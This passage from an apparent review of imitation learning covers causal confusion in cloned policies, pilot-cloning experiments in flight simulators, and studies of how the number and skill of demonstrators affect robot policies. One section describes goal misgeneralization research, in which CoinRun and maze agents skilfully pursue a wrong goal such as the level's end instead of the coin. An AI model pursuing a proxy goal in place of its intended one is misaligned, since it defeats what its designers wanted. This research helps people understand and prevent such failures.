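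To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues used two simulated control tasks and three Atari games, with computer-generated demonstrations. They trained identical networks with and without information about the demonstrator's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Policies with this information either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it or never caught up. In Pong, the policy with the extra number predicted held-out expert actions better but played worse. Demonstrators often repeat their last action, so a policy can predict them well by copying that action, even though this makes it play badly.

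De Haan and colleagues also point to an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted the expert's driving better than one that didn't. But it covered 145 units of distance instead of 269 and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. Collision counts varied a great deal, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

To fix this, they tried to find which inputs the expert actually responds to. They trained one network to act with any combination of its inputs hidden, then searched for the combination that worked best. With 30 inputs there are about a billion combinations, so they estimated the usefulness of each input separately. For the two control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough.

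Another approach was to ask the expert what to do in the situations where the different versions of the policy disagreed most. This took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds in one control task and tens of thousands in the other to score similarly. In an afternoon, a surgeon could answer 20 questions such as "would you still cut if the suction tube weren't there?"

The questions didn't help in the Atari games, though. The method works best when each input describes one separate thing, but a pixel of surgical video can mix several. When de Haan and colleagues mixed together the inputs of one control task, the method's score after 20 questions fell from −140 to −165.

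Later researchers looked for methods that don't require consulting the expert. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a method that needs only the recordings, but it deals only with policies that repeat the previous action. Swamy and colleagues proved that preventing this error in general requires interaction, so they doubt that any such method can have strong guarantees. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary the task's starting conditions, which for a stitch might mean moving the suction tube beforehand. They proved that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that the expert uses. They tested it on balancing a pole and moving a simple arm, both much easier than surgery.

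These methods have not produced a general solution. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls causal confusion a "standing hazard" and finds that each form of it has needed its own fix, apart from the expensive option of questioning the expert throughout training. It describes recent general-purpose robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction they were given. In one training problem it analyses, the network can match part of its target exactly by copying its input, so more data would not remove the shortcut.

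### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

A policy can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. This matters for imitation learning because engineers often follow it with reinforcement learning, using a reward they wrote or inferred from the expert.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play simple video games by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. In CoinRun, the agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles and enemies skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

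Other games produced other wrong goals:

- Agents trained to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials.
- An agent earned points for opening chests, in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chests, although it needed only half.

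This kind of failure is harder to notice than clumsiness because a robot that has learned to put the needle where the mark usually is, instead of on the mark, will sew fluently whether or not the mark has moved. The suturing robot that received no target dots could only learn the usual position. But the CoinRun agent could see the coin and was rewarded for reaching it, and it still learned to run to the right.

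In CoinRun, varied training greatly reduced the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that first trained only with the coin at the end, then learned to pursue it by continuing to train on the new levels, where it received no reward.

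The amount of variety needed differs by task. In the cheese maze, agents kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. Engineers also have to guess which features to vary. They can easily move a mark around on mock tissue, but they may not think to change the thread's colour or the side on which the assistant stands. They can't move a patient's artery, so they would have to look for patients whose anatomy differs in the right way or use a simulator.

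## Copying pilots in flight simulators

Flight simulators are convenient for copying a skill because they log every movement of the controls, engineers can change the wind or the starting position, and crashes hurt nobody. Researchers have trained autopilots on recordings of simulator pilots since the early 1990s.

### Three volunteers, three autopilots

*Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie, 1992) describes the best-known of the early experiments, which used a simulated Cessna. The subjects were volunteers, not elite pilots. They used a mouse as the control stick and keys to change the thrust and flaps. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, lists the seven stages of their flight plan: take off and climb to 2,000 feet, level out, turn right, turn left to head back, line up with the runway, descend, and land.

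The team started with 20 volunteers. But people fly the same plan in different ways, and the learning program needed many examples of one way of flying it. So the team cut the group to three people, who each flew the plan 30 times.

Whenever a pilot changed a control, the simulator recorded the new setting along with 15 measurements of the aircraft, such as its altitude, airspeed and bank angle. A flight produced up to 1,000 of these events, and the data set had about 90,000. People take at least a second to respond to something sudden, so the researchers paired each action with the state of the aircraft some time earlier. They had to estimate the delay because nobody could tell exactly what the pilot had responded to.

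A program called C4.5 turned the events into *decision trees*, chains of yes-or-no questions that end in an action. During take-off, one tree controlled the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose. If the nose was more than 4° above the horizon, the tree left the stick level. Otherwise, it pulled the stick back hard once the aircraft was moving.

Each autopilot had separate trees for the elevators, the ailerons (which bank the aircraft), the thrust and the flaps. Each of the seven stages had its own set of four trees, for a total of 28 per pilot. In the left turn, one tree banked the aircraft while another pulled the nose up harder as the bank grew steeper. Neither tree used the other's output, but together they flew a coordinated turn. The researchers wrote the code that switched from one stage to the next, so the autopilots did not have to learn the order of the manoeuvres.

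Each autopilot learned from only one of the three people because their methods conflicted. To hold a steady altitude, one adjusted the throttle and the other two adjusted the elevators. Either method works, but an autopilot trained on all three might raise the nose and add power at the same time, and climb too far. Sammut calls the throttle the preferred method, so an autopilot that followed the majority would have learned the less preferred one.

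### The clean-up effect

The autopilots flew very smoothly, and the researchers thought training had removed some of the pilots' mistakes. They called this the *clean-up effect*, in which a copy performs more smoothly than its demonstrator because training discards the demonstrator's stray errors. Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie had seen it in 1990 in controllers trained to copy people balancing a pole.

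In the flying experiment, the explanation was *pruning*. A tree big enough to fit every event would reproduce the pilot's lapses of attention and the hasty corrections that followed. Pruning removes branches based on only a few examples, so it keeps the pilot's regular actions and drops occasional slips. The researchers pruned each tree more and more until it could no longer control the aircraft, then kept the smallest version that still could.

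Pruning was only one reason the autopilot flew smoothly. The autopilot also set each control to the average of several recent outputs, which would have smoothed its movements even without pruning. The researchers also chose the trees by flying them in the simulator, so trees that fitted the recordings but flew badly never reached the final autopilot.

The effect also appeared in other tasks. Urbančič and Bratko trained 12 volunteers to operate a simulated container crane, whose load swings on a rope. Sammut reports that a copy outperformed the operator it was trained on. Six of the volunteers saw only dials and didn't know they were driving a crane, yet they did as well as the six who saw a picture of it.

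In *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, Michie and Camacho (1994) moved on to a simulated F-16 fighter. Their autopilot consisted of 72 learned behaviours, each handling one control during one part of the mission, under a flight plan that detected when each stage began. It controlled the aircraft more tightly than the one person whose flying it had copied.

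### Why "good pilots are bad"

A copy that flies more tightly than a person in familiar conditions may still fail in unfamiliar ones. Camacho and Brazdil (2001), in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, report that the 1994 experiments showed the F-16 autopilot was not robust. The Cessna and crane copies had the same weakness. According to Sammut, they couldn't handle much variation in the starting conditions or much disturbance during the task.

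The 1992 team had noticed one cause, remarking that "good pilots are bad" as sources of data. In calm air, a good pilot who has reached the right altitude and heading has nothing more to do, so the recording contains almost no corrections. Ross and colleagues later found the same problem in video games, where the recordings lacked examples of recovering from mistakes.

Arentz found a remedy in 1994 by adding random disturbances, such as turbulence, to the simulator during the recorded flights. The copies trained on these flights coped with a wider range of conditions. Zhang and colleagues later disturbed their simulated experts in a similar way.

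Turbulence doesn't necessarily correct a rule that reverses cause and effect. One of the 1992 autopilots learned to set its thrust according to airspeed, although airspeed depends mainly on thrust. The rule fits the recordings because high thrust and high speed tend to occur together. But if a gust slowed the aircraft, such a rule could keep the thrust low just when a pilot would increase it. The researchers could find this early case of causal confusion because they could read the decision tree, whereas the same error in a large neural network might go unnoticed until the aircraft slowed down.

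### A closer comparison between pilot and copy

Camacho and Brazdil tried to make the F-16 copies more robust and compared them with their demonstrator. The only pilot was one of the two researchers. He flew 90 level left turns, each with a randomly chosen altitude, bank angle and final heading. The simulator sampled the flights ten times a second, giving about 481,000 samples, or more than 13 hours of flying. It didn't draw the landscape, so he had to fly by the instruments and had less chance to respond to something that wasn't recorded.

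Earlier copies had to learn a control setting for every kind of situation. The new copies received the aircraft's deviations from its targets, then decided whether to change a control and by how much. They waited for each change to take effect before making another. Camacho and Brazdil thought this was closer to how people fly. Using deviations also let the researchers combine flights with different targets, because being 50 feet too low calls for a similar correction at any target altitude.

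They trained the copies on half of the flights and tested them on the other half. The table shows the average distance from each target on the test flights. One copy used C4.5, a decision tree that chooses among fixed categories of action, and the other used CART, which predicts a number.

| | Altitude (feet) | Climb rate (feet per minute) | Bank angle (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 21 | 194 | 0.71 |
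| Copy using C4.5 | 34 | 94 | 0.5 |
| Copy using CART | 14 | 104 | 0.4 |

The CART copy stayed closer than the pilot to all three targets, and the C4.5 copy stayed closer to two. This is better evidence for a clean-up effect than a general impression of smoothness would be, but part of the advantage may come from attention, because a person has to look from one instrument to another while the copies received all their inputs at once. Camacho and Brazdil also designed the goals and the two-step method of correction that the copies started with, so not all of the copies' skill came from the recordings.

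The copies flew well even though they were poor at predicting the pilot's individual actions. The CART copy misjudged whether he would change a control in about 37% of test cases. A third copy, which used logical rules and equations, predicted the size of his corrections slightly better than CART, so an engineer choosing by that measure would have picked it. But it couldn't complete the 90 flights. Its equations could produce very large control movements when the aircraft strayed beyond the conditions in the recordings.

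### Learning goals separately from control

Camacho and Brazdil gave their copies the targets, but a more complete copy would also learn what the pilot was aiming for at each point in the flight. Sammut notes that skilled operators usually know their goals, even when they can't explain how they move the controls, so one possibility is to ask them.

Stirling did this in CHURPS (1995). The expert rated how strongly each control affected each quantity, from 0 to 1, and someone specified the goals of each stage precisely. For example, "turn left" became "bank at 25° ± 2° while keeping the pitch and speed within set limits". In *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, Bain and Sammut (2001) report that CHURPS flew more smoothly and robustly than plain cloning but needed much more help from the expert.

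Their own method, GRAIL, instead learns two sets of rules from recordings. *Goal rules* specify what the aircraft should be doing. In one learned example, the nose should point 10° up from shortly after take-off until about 1,900 feet, then 4° up, and then 2° up near 2,000 feet. *Effect rules* describe what each control does, such as how quickly a given elevator setting raises the nose. The autopilot finds the current goal, then looks up a control setting that should achieve it.

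Effect rules always run from a control to its result, which prevents the mistake of treating airspeed as the reason for the thrust. However, the throttle was the hardest control to model, and Bain and Sammut were still working on it. Its effect on airspeed depends on the angle of the nose and seems to take longer to appear than the effects of other controls.

For take-off, GRAIL needed one recorded flight instead of the older autopilot's 30, and its program had 65 lines instead of 221. For the approach and landing, it used five flights instead of 30 and 680 lines instead of 8,542, but it failed to land, which the older autopilot had managed to do. Needing so few flights would be valuable with an elite pilot. But goal rules learned from a single take-off by one person may include whatever was peculiar to that flight.

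In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut (2003) extended this approach with a system that learned goal settings separately from the skill of achieving them. It flew a realistic simulated aircraft in turbulence and could reuse what it had learned on a flight path that included new manoeuvres. A system that learns how to reach a chosen bank angle can use that skill in many turns, instead of only reproducing the left turn it was shown.

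Suc, Bratko and Sammut (2004), in *Learning to Fly Simple and Robust*, used recordings of one pilot to constrain a search for a good autopilot. Some of the constraints were *qualitative*, meaning that they gave the direction of a relationship without exact numbers. An example would be "the further below the target altitude, the faster the climb". The resulting autopilots were simpler, more robust and easier to understand than direct copies of the pilot. They also depended less on the pilot, because the search determined whatever the recordings left open.

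Also in 2004, Morales and Sammut used the conflicting actions that had led the 1992 team to build separate autopilots. Cloning suggested several actions for the same situation, and reinforcement learning chose among them. Their autopilot learned to fly through different points in space and in different levels of turbulence. The reward determines which of the conflicting actions the autopilot learns to take, so researchers don't have to decide in advance whose habits to copy.

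### Pooling amateurs and keeping their best flights

Freitas, Camacho and Silva (2023), in *Performing Aerobatic Maneuver with Imitation Learning*, went back to a larger group. They recorded 25 amateur volunteers from their university, some of whom had never flown a simulator before, and pooled their flights to avoid the bias of relying on one or two people. The volunteers flew a simulated Extra 300S, a stunt plane, through three manoeuvres:

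- an Immelmann, which is half a loop upwards followed by half a roll
- a Split-S, which is half a roll followed by half a loop downwards
- a Half Cuban Eight, which is most of a loop, half a roll on the way down, and a return to level flight.

Pooling may have caused less trouble here than in 1992 because the volunteers could differ in fewer ways. Each manoeuvre has a prescribed shape, everyone flew at full throttle, and the copies controlled only the elevators and ailerons.

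The researchers scored each of the 472 attempts on measures such as how round the loop was and how far the aircraft drifted sideways. For each manoeuvre, they then trained one neural network on all the attempts and others on the best 90%, 75% and 60%. They had each of the 12 networks fly five times.

Removing bad attempts generally helped, up to a point. For the Immelmann, the copy trained on the best 75% of attempts was the most consistent, and the one trained on the best 60% (fewer than 100 attempts) did worse. For the Half Cuban Eight, the copy trained on the best 60% scored highest, but it would start the manoeuvre only at close to 200 knots, although the aircraft could complete the loop from 140 knots and had a top speed of 240. This was probably because selecting for quality had also removed most of the slower entries. The researchers preferred the copy trained on the best 75%, which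 was less restricted.

For the Split-S, the researchers preferred the copy trained on the best 90%. Four of its five flights scored in the best quarter of the volunteers' attempts. A copy no better than a randomly chosen human attempt would do this well about 1.6% of the time, but with 12 such copies, the chance that at least one would is about 17%. The same scoring system selected the training flights and judged the results, so any fault in it would have affected both. Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that five flights per copy are too few for advanced statistics. Their results suggest that a copy can beat most of a group of amateurs, but don't show that it can match an aerobatic pilot.

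### Copies of instructors and students

A copy of a pilot can be useful as a tutor, without flying the aircraft itself. In *Augmenting Flight Training with AI to Efficiently Train Pilots* (2023), Guevarra, Das and colleagues built one by copying qualified flight instructors, who are in short supply. They don't say how many instructors they recorded. The data consist of 25 trials of 30 seconds each, in which the pilot turned towards a new heading up to 30° away and kept the aircraft straight and level.

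The tutor runs the copy alongside the student and compares their pitch and roll commands. When either differs by more than a set amount, the screen shows one line for the student and another for the copy, and the student tries to bring them together. Guevarra and colleagues left it to future work to find out whether this feedback helps students learn.

This makes the copied instructor's behaviour the standard for everyone the tutor teaches. An instructor might hold altitude with the elevators, as two of the three volunteers did in 1992. A student who used the throttle instead would make different pitch movements, and the tutor might mark these as errors even if the aircraft stayed exactly level. Comparing the student's altitude and heading with the target values would avoid this, but would miss a bad habit that hadn't yet affected the flight.

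Anderson, Draper and Peterson (2000) copied student pilots instead. Their neural network split each student's behaviour into sets of skills. This might help an instructor see which skills the student still lacked and choose exercises to match. The clean-up effect would be a drawback here, because a copy that dropped the student's mistakes would hide them from the instructor.

Engineers also use simulated pilots to test aircraft. Camacho and Brazdil mention that Westland Helicopters used models of pilots to predict the loads on its rotors. If clean-up made a model fly more smoothly than real pilots do, the predicted loads could be too low. Clean-up is therefore an improvement only if the engineers want the model to fly well rather than realistically.

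### From the simulator to a real aircraft

Simulators are good for comparing ways of training a copy of a pilot. Researchers can add turbulence or remove the worst recordings while keeping the aircraft and the task the same, and they can let the aircraft crash as often as necessary. If a copy succeeds in a simulator, the recordings and whatever the engineers added together contained enough information to fly that simulated aircraft.

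A real aircraft may behave differently from a simulated one. Bain and Sammut disabled the rudder in their simulator after being advised that the software modelled it incorrectly. But a copy could learn to compensate for a fault that nobody has noticed, and tests in the same simulator wouldn't reveal the problem. Real pilots also feel the aircraft accelerate and shake, which someone steering with a mouse doesn't. Camacho and Brazdil left out the landscape, which gave the pilot and the copy similar information but made the task less like landing by eye.

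The safety evidence is also thin by aviation standards. Camacho and Brazdil's C4.5 copy completed all 90 turns without a crash, but half were the missions that had supplied its training data. Even if all 90 were independent tests, its true crash rate could be as high as 3.3% at 95% confidence. That figure applies only to level left turns in that simulator, not to conditions such as engine failure or ice.

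The small number of pilots limits what we can conclude from the experiments about pilots in general. Two of the three volunteers in 1992 used the elevators, which would be compatible with anywhere from 9% to 99% of pilots doing so if the three had been a random sample. Freitas and colleagues had enough people to test how well a copy of some volunteers predicted the others, but they compared their copies with the whole group instead. Most of the demonstrators in these experiments were volunteers or researchers, so a copy that flew more steadily than its demonstrator may still have flown much worse than an elite pilot.

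## Experiments that vary the number and skill of demonstrators

Suppose two people each show a robot how to carry a cup past a vase. One always passes 10 cm to the left of it, and the other always passes 10 cm to the right. A policy trained with squared error settles on the sideways position $u$ that makes this average smallest:

$$\tfrac12(u-10)^2+\tfrac12(u+10)^2 = u^2+100$$

The answer is $u=0$, so the robot hits the vase, and more demonstrations from the same two people wouldn't change that. Conflicts like this led the 1992 flying team to build a separate autopilot for each of its three pilots. Robotics teams usually pool their operators' recordings, so they need a policy that can keep the two routes separate or a way to make the recordings more alike.

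### Policies that can represent several alternatives

A *mixture* policy outputs several candidate actions, each with its own probability and spread. It could give left and right a probability of one half each, and the robot would pick one at random. Diffusion and flow policies start from random numbers and turn them into an action over several steps, so some starting numbers can result in going left and others in going right.

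Many researchers credited the success of diffusion and flow policies to this ability. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation by comparing flow policies with ordinary regression policies that used the same modern networks, on 28 common benchmarks. The flow policies did more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that needed high precision.

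In the Push-T benchmark, a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target and can go around the block on either side. Pan and colleagues sampled actions from a flow policy at the point where both sides were equally good, and every sample went the same way. Averaging 64 samples before acting lowered success only from 97% to 95%. If the samples had been split between left and right, their average would have sent the robot into the block.

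They attribute this to sparse data. A robot almost never sees exactly the same camera image twice, so a flexible network can learn to go left from one image and right from a slightly different one without averaging them. The robot avoids the vase, but the side it takes may depend on which recording the scene resembles.

### One operator or six

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes robomimic, the best-known controlled comparison of demonstrators. One experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each task by remote control. Six others recorded 50 each, and the researchers classed two as experienced, two as adequate and two as inexperienced.

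The table shows success rates on a simulated task in which a robot arm fits a square nut onto a rod. The policies in the last column also used observations from the previous few moments, which helps because people don't act only on what they see at that instant.

| Demonstrators | Demonstrations | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One experienced | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| All six, mixed skill | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
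| Two experienced | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Two adequate | 100 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Two inexperienced | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Two experienced and two inexperienced | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Policies trained on the single operator's recordings did better than those trained on the larger mixed set. But adding the inexperienced operators' recordings to those of the two experienced ones raised success from 66.0% to 73.3% for policies with memory, while lowering it for policies without memory. So the value of weak demonstrations depends on the learning method as well as on the demonstrators.

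The group of six included beginners, so the first two rows can't show whether six demonstrators are worse than one. A fairer comparison uses about 90 demonstrations from experienced operators only, and robomimic's published figures for it are nearly equal, at 67.3% for the single operator and 66.0% for the pair.

### What mixing operators costs

In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) used robomimic's recordings to estimate how many demonstrations from one group of operators it takes to match a given number from another. They trained 768 policies on the nut task, with training sets of 12 to 100 demonstrations. A set from the inexperienced operators had to be 1.55 times as large as one from the experienced operators to give the same success rate within robomimic's 25-second limit.

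Much of that difference came from slowness. The inexperienced operators took nearly twice as long, and so did the policies trained on their demonstrations. When Guo and colleagues allowed 100 seconds, the ratio fell to 1.11. On an easier task, moving a can between bins, it fell only from 1.88 to 1.61, so slowness explained only part of the difference there.

Mixing the two groups had a further cost. If each demonstration were worth as much in a mixed set as in a set from its own group, a half-and-half set would need to be larger than an all-experienced one by a factor of

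$$\frac{1}{0.5+0.5/1.55}\approx 1.22$$

The true factor was about 1.37, and the average excess over the prediction was 13%. The excess remained at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds, and also when training drew on each demonstration equally often, so the length of the slower recordings didn't explain it. With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, policies trained only on inexperienced operators succeeded 52% of the time. Replacing half of those demonstrations with better ones lowered the success rate to 47%.

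This is compatible with the earlier finding that *adding* weak demonstrations helps, which Guo and colleagues confirmed. More data helped, but less than it would have if the operators had all worked the same way.

The comparison closest to the case of elite experts is between training on one of the two experienced operators and training on both. With 40 demonstrations in total in each case, policies trained on one operator had about 1.8 times the odds of success of policies trained on both. For example, if the pooled policy succeeded 35% of the time, the single-operator policies would succeed about 50% of the time. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is about 1.2 to 2.7, but it reflects variation between training runs, not between people, so demonstrations from another pair of experienced operators might conflict more or hardly at all.

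### Differences in speed

Operators can differ in the path they take or in how fast they follow it. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, argue that differences in path are often worth keeping but differences in speed mostly add noise. Their evidence comes from AgiBot World, a collection of more than a million recordings made on one type of robot.

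They first tested what kind of variety helps in a large collection of recordings that a general-purpose model learns from before engineers adapt it to particular tasks. They drew three samples, each a tenth of the collection, and scored the adapted models from 0 to 1 on wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich. The average score was 0.33 with a sample from only a few scenes, 0.36 with a sample from only a few relevant tasks, and 0.46 with a sample spread over all scenes and tasks, although fewer of the recordings in that last sample used the skills being tested. Variety of scenes mattered most when the researchers changed the objects or added visual distractions.

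Variety among operators had a different effect. Shi and colleagues' policies use action chunking, with the same number of actions in every chunk. If two people reach for the same slice of bread along the same path but at different speeds, the faster person may get there within the next second while the slower one gets only halfway. The policy then has conflicting targets for nearly identical images.

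To address the conflict, Shi and colleagues trained a second network to predict the usual speed from the camera images. Making everyone move at one constant speed would have removed the conflict, but also the slow approach that a delicate step needs. For each training example, they chose the stretch of recording whose total movement came closest to the prediction and resampled it to the standard number of actions, limiting how far it could be stretched or compressed.

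| Stage at which they corrected speed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.46 |
| Initial training only | 0.49 |
| Adaptation to the task only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.53 |

Shi and colleagues equate the 15% gain, from 0.46 to 0.53, to using 2.5 times as much initial training data. With the full collection, the gain was smaller, from 0.58 to 0.64. It was larger with only 15 demonstrations of the final task, where correcting speed raised the sandwich score from 0.35 to 0.52. That is encouraging for projects that can get only a few recordings from an expert.

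However, Shi and colleagues never varied the number of operators. A single operator also moves at different speeds on different attempts, and the correction removes those differences too. The experiment therefore shows that variation in speed can be harmful, but not how much of the harm comes from using several operators.

They also warn that the method doesn't suit dynamic tasks such as table tennis, where the speed of a movement is part of the skill. A smash slowed to the average speed for similar images would be a different shot. Similarly, if a surgeon slows down because she feels resistance that the camera doesn't show, the correction would treat her caution as noise.

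### Pauses, slowing and a change of operators

In *Improving Robotic Imitation Learning via Trajectory Standardization*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) varied the number of people demonstrating a task to a real robot. The robot had to put one cube on a plate and stack another on top. When trained on 150 demonstrations from one operator, it succeeded in 48.6% of 72 trials. When trained on 50 from each of three operators, it succeeded in 22.2%.

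Both figures come from the usual practice of keeping every third moment of a recording. Yang and colleagues instead kept moments that were about equally far apart, counting changes in velocity as well as distance moved. This removes pauses but keeps more of the slowdown before contact. It raised the success rate to 72.2% with one operator and 45.8% with three.

Yang and colleagues conclude that their method compensates for differences between operators. But cleaning up the timing improved the one-operator and three-operator policies by the same amount, so the gap between them stayed at 26.4 percentage points. That gap might come from conflicting paths or from lower skill, since the researchers don't report matching the operators for skill.

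Their test of the method's settings shows that such cleaning can easily go wrong. Halving the weight on changes in velocity cut success at stacking from 72.2% to 45.8%, because the policy had too few examples of slowing down before contact. In early trials with no weight on these changes, the method removed the grasp from the recordings. Removing every slow moment from a surgeon's recordings could likewise remove the parts that need the most skill.

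### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

Instead of making the recordings more alike, engineers can give some people more influence than others. ILEED, which Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) present in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimates skill without being told who is good. It needs only to know who made each recording. When there are a limited number of possible actions, it assumes that demonstrator $i$ chooses action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

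$$P_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i}{|A|}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy, $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, and $\rho_i$ is the person's skill, from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for ideal behaviour. Training searches for the policy and skill levels that together make the recorded actions most probable. A more detailed version lets skill vary with the situation, so one person can count as good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming.

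On robomimic's nut task, ILEED did better than cloning with memory on every smaller subset of operators. With demonstrations from the two experienced operators, for example, success rose from 66.0% to 72.7%. On the full set of six, where differences in skill should matter most, both methods scored 78.0%, so the gains may not come mainly from telling good operators from bad ones.

Beliaev and colleagues also tested the skill estimates on chess endgames, with players divided into five groups by rating. ILEED put the groups in the right order, with estimates from 0.9207 to 0.9329, but the top two groups differed by only 0.0001. None of the players was rated above about 2000, so the test doesn't show that ILEED can separate elite players.

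The formula has a more basic problem with elite experts, because it treats any departure from the ideal policy as randomness. Suppose six surgeons face the same recurring decision, and five always go left while the sixth always goes right. The best fit is an ideal policy that always goes left and a skill of zero for the sixth surgeon. Her choice never varied and may be the best one, but the method has no data on outcomes, so it can only score surgeons by agreement. Data on other decisions could raise her score but wouldn't show that her route was better.

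### Filtering the recordings

Other methods score individual demonstrations and discard or downweight those with low scores. Guo and colleagues describe two from 2025. DemInf scores a demonstration highly if it adds to the *mutual information* between situations and actions, which is high when actions vary overall but are predictable from the situation. CUPID estimates how much each demonstration affects how well the policy performs when run.

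The DemInf paper checks its scores against robomimic's skill labels. This shows whether a filter can recognize experienced operators, but discarding everyone else's demonstrations may still be a mistake. In robomimic, the policy with memory succeeded 78.0% of the time when trained on all six operators and 66.0% with only the best two. A filter helps only if the gain in data quality outweighs the loss in quantity, and it might also discard a rare recovery because the actions look unusual.

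A filter based on predictability also depends on what the policy can observe. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), a study of people controlling robot hands, argues that consistency between attempts makes a demonstration good, but that the actions must be consistent given what the policy observes. A surgeon who always responds the same way to tension in a thread will look erratic if the recording doesn't show the tension.

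### Consistency and coverage

A single demonstrator's consistency can become a weakness. *DiscoDemo* (2026) compares ways of generating robot demonstrations by reinforcement learning. Without a reward for variety, the generator often found one direct solution, and policies trained on it were the fastest when they succeeded. But they had little training data to guide them once they strayed from that path, so they succeeded less often overall.

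Too much variety can also hurt performance. In *Geometric Entropy* (2026), three people recorded demonstrations at five levels of variety in path shape, with 100 demonstrations in each set. Across simulated and real tasks, success often rose with variety at first and then fell. It fell at lower levels of variety for policies that were already good at a task. Several people may also make different mistakes, and chess experiments suggest that these can cancel out.

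One demonstrator can provide some of this coverage if researchers record several solutions from the same starting state. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation of a robot unloading boxes from a truck. The demonstrator was a planning program that chose boxes and grasps partly at random. At a randomly chosen tenth of the moments in each run, the researchers had the program generate ten plans from the same state. They compared the resulting policy with one trained on ordinary recordings of the same total size.

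At one moment, four grasps were possible. Ten samples from the new policy included three of them, while all ten from the ordinary policy included only one. When the robot could simulate several candidate actions and carry out the best, this variety helped the new policy succeed more often and unload boxes faster than the ordinary one. Ordinary recordings may be enough when data are plentiful. In a simpler artificial task, training on them worked about as well once there were 100,000 examples.

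Collecting the extra plans took about 30 times as much computing as ordinary recording. A surgeon in a simulator could also restart from the same moment and sew the stitch in different ways, but each extra solution would take more of her time. She could describe alternatives during a real operation, though nobody would find out whether they worked. If asked for ten alternatives, she might also include some she would never choose.

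### How far this applies to elite experts

Some of these findings should carry over to elite experts. Conflicting speeds and paths make training harder at any skill level. Guo and colleagues' result suggests that, when recordings are scarce, 40 from one skilled person are better than 20 from each of two. If a team already has one surgeon's recordings, adding other people's is usually worth testing, with each recording labelled by person so that engineers can separate them again.

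The estimated effects of demonstrator skill are harder to apply to elite surgeons. Robomimic's experienced operators were practised at controlling a robot arm remotely, but almost anyone could do the tasks by hand. Much of their advantage on the nut task was speed, whereas elite surgeons are more likely to stand out in method or judgement. The success rate for placing a nut also doesn't measure how gently a robot handles tissue.

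These experiments also tested robots on new object positions and sometimes new scenes, but not on whether their policies matched what a new expert would do. Although one consistent surgeon may be the best source of demonstrations for a robot that only has to suture well, she is a poor source for a model meant to represent surgeons in general.

Researchers could separate the effect of the number of experts from the effect of their skill by recording six surgeons with similar patient outcomes. They could train policies on each surgeon alone, on each of the 15 possible pairs, and on all six, using the same total number of stitches each time. If the policies trained on pairs did worse on average than those trained on one surgeon, the cause would be mixing demonstrators. If only some pairs did worse, the researchers would need to find out which habits conflict before deciding whom to record next.

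## Experiments in which a copy outperforms its demonstrators

A model trained on several people's recordings can outperform everyone it imitated, although pooling recordings can also produce a worse robot than training on one person. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines *transcendence* as a case in which a model trained only to imitate has a higher average score than its best demonstrator over a set of test situations.

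### Why an exact copy can't beat the best expert

Suppose $k$ experts contribute equally to the data in every situation, and a model with unlimited data learns to imitate the pool perfectly. If expert $i$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability $f_i(a\mid s)$, the model takes it with probability

$$\bar f(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(a\mid s)$$

The model therefore behaves as if it picked one of the experts at random for each decision and did what that expert would do. Its average score $R$ is the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best of them:

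$$R(\bar f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i)$$

If three surgeons score 70, 80 and 90, a model that copies all three exactly scores 80, their average. The theory treats each decision separately, so it leaves out compounding errors, which would usually lower the copy's score below that average.

### How imitation becomes a vote

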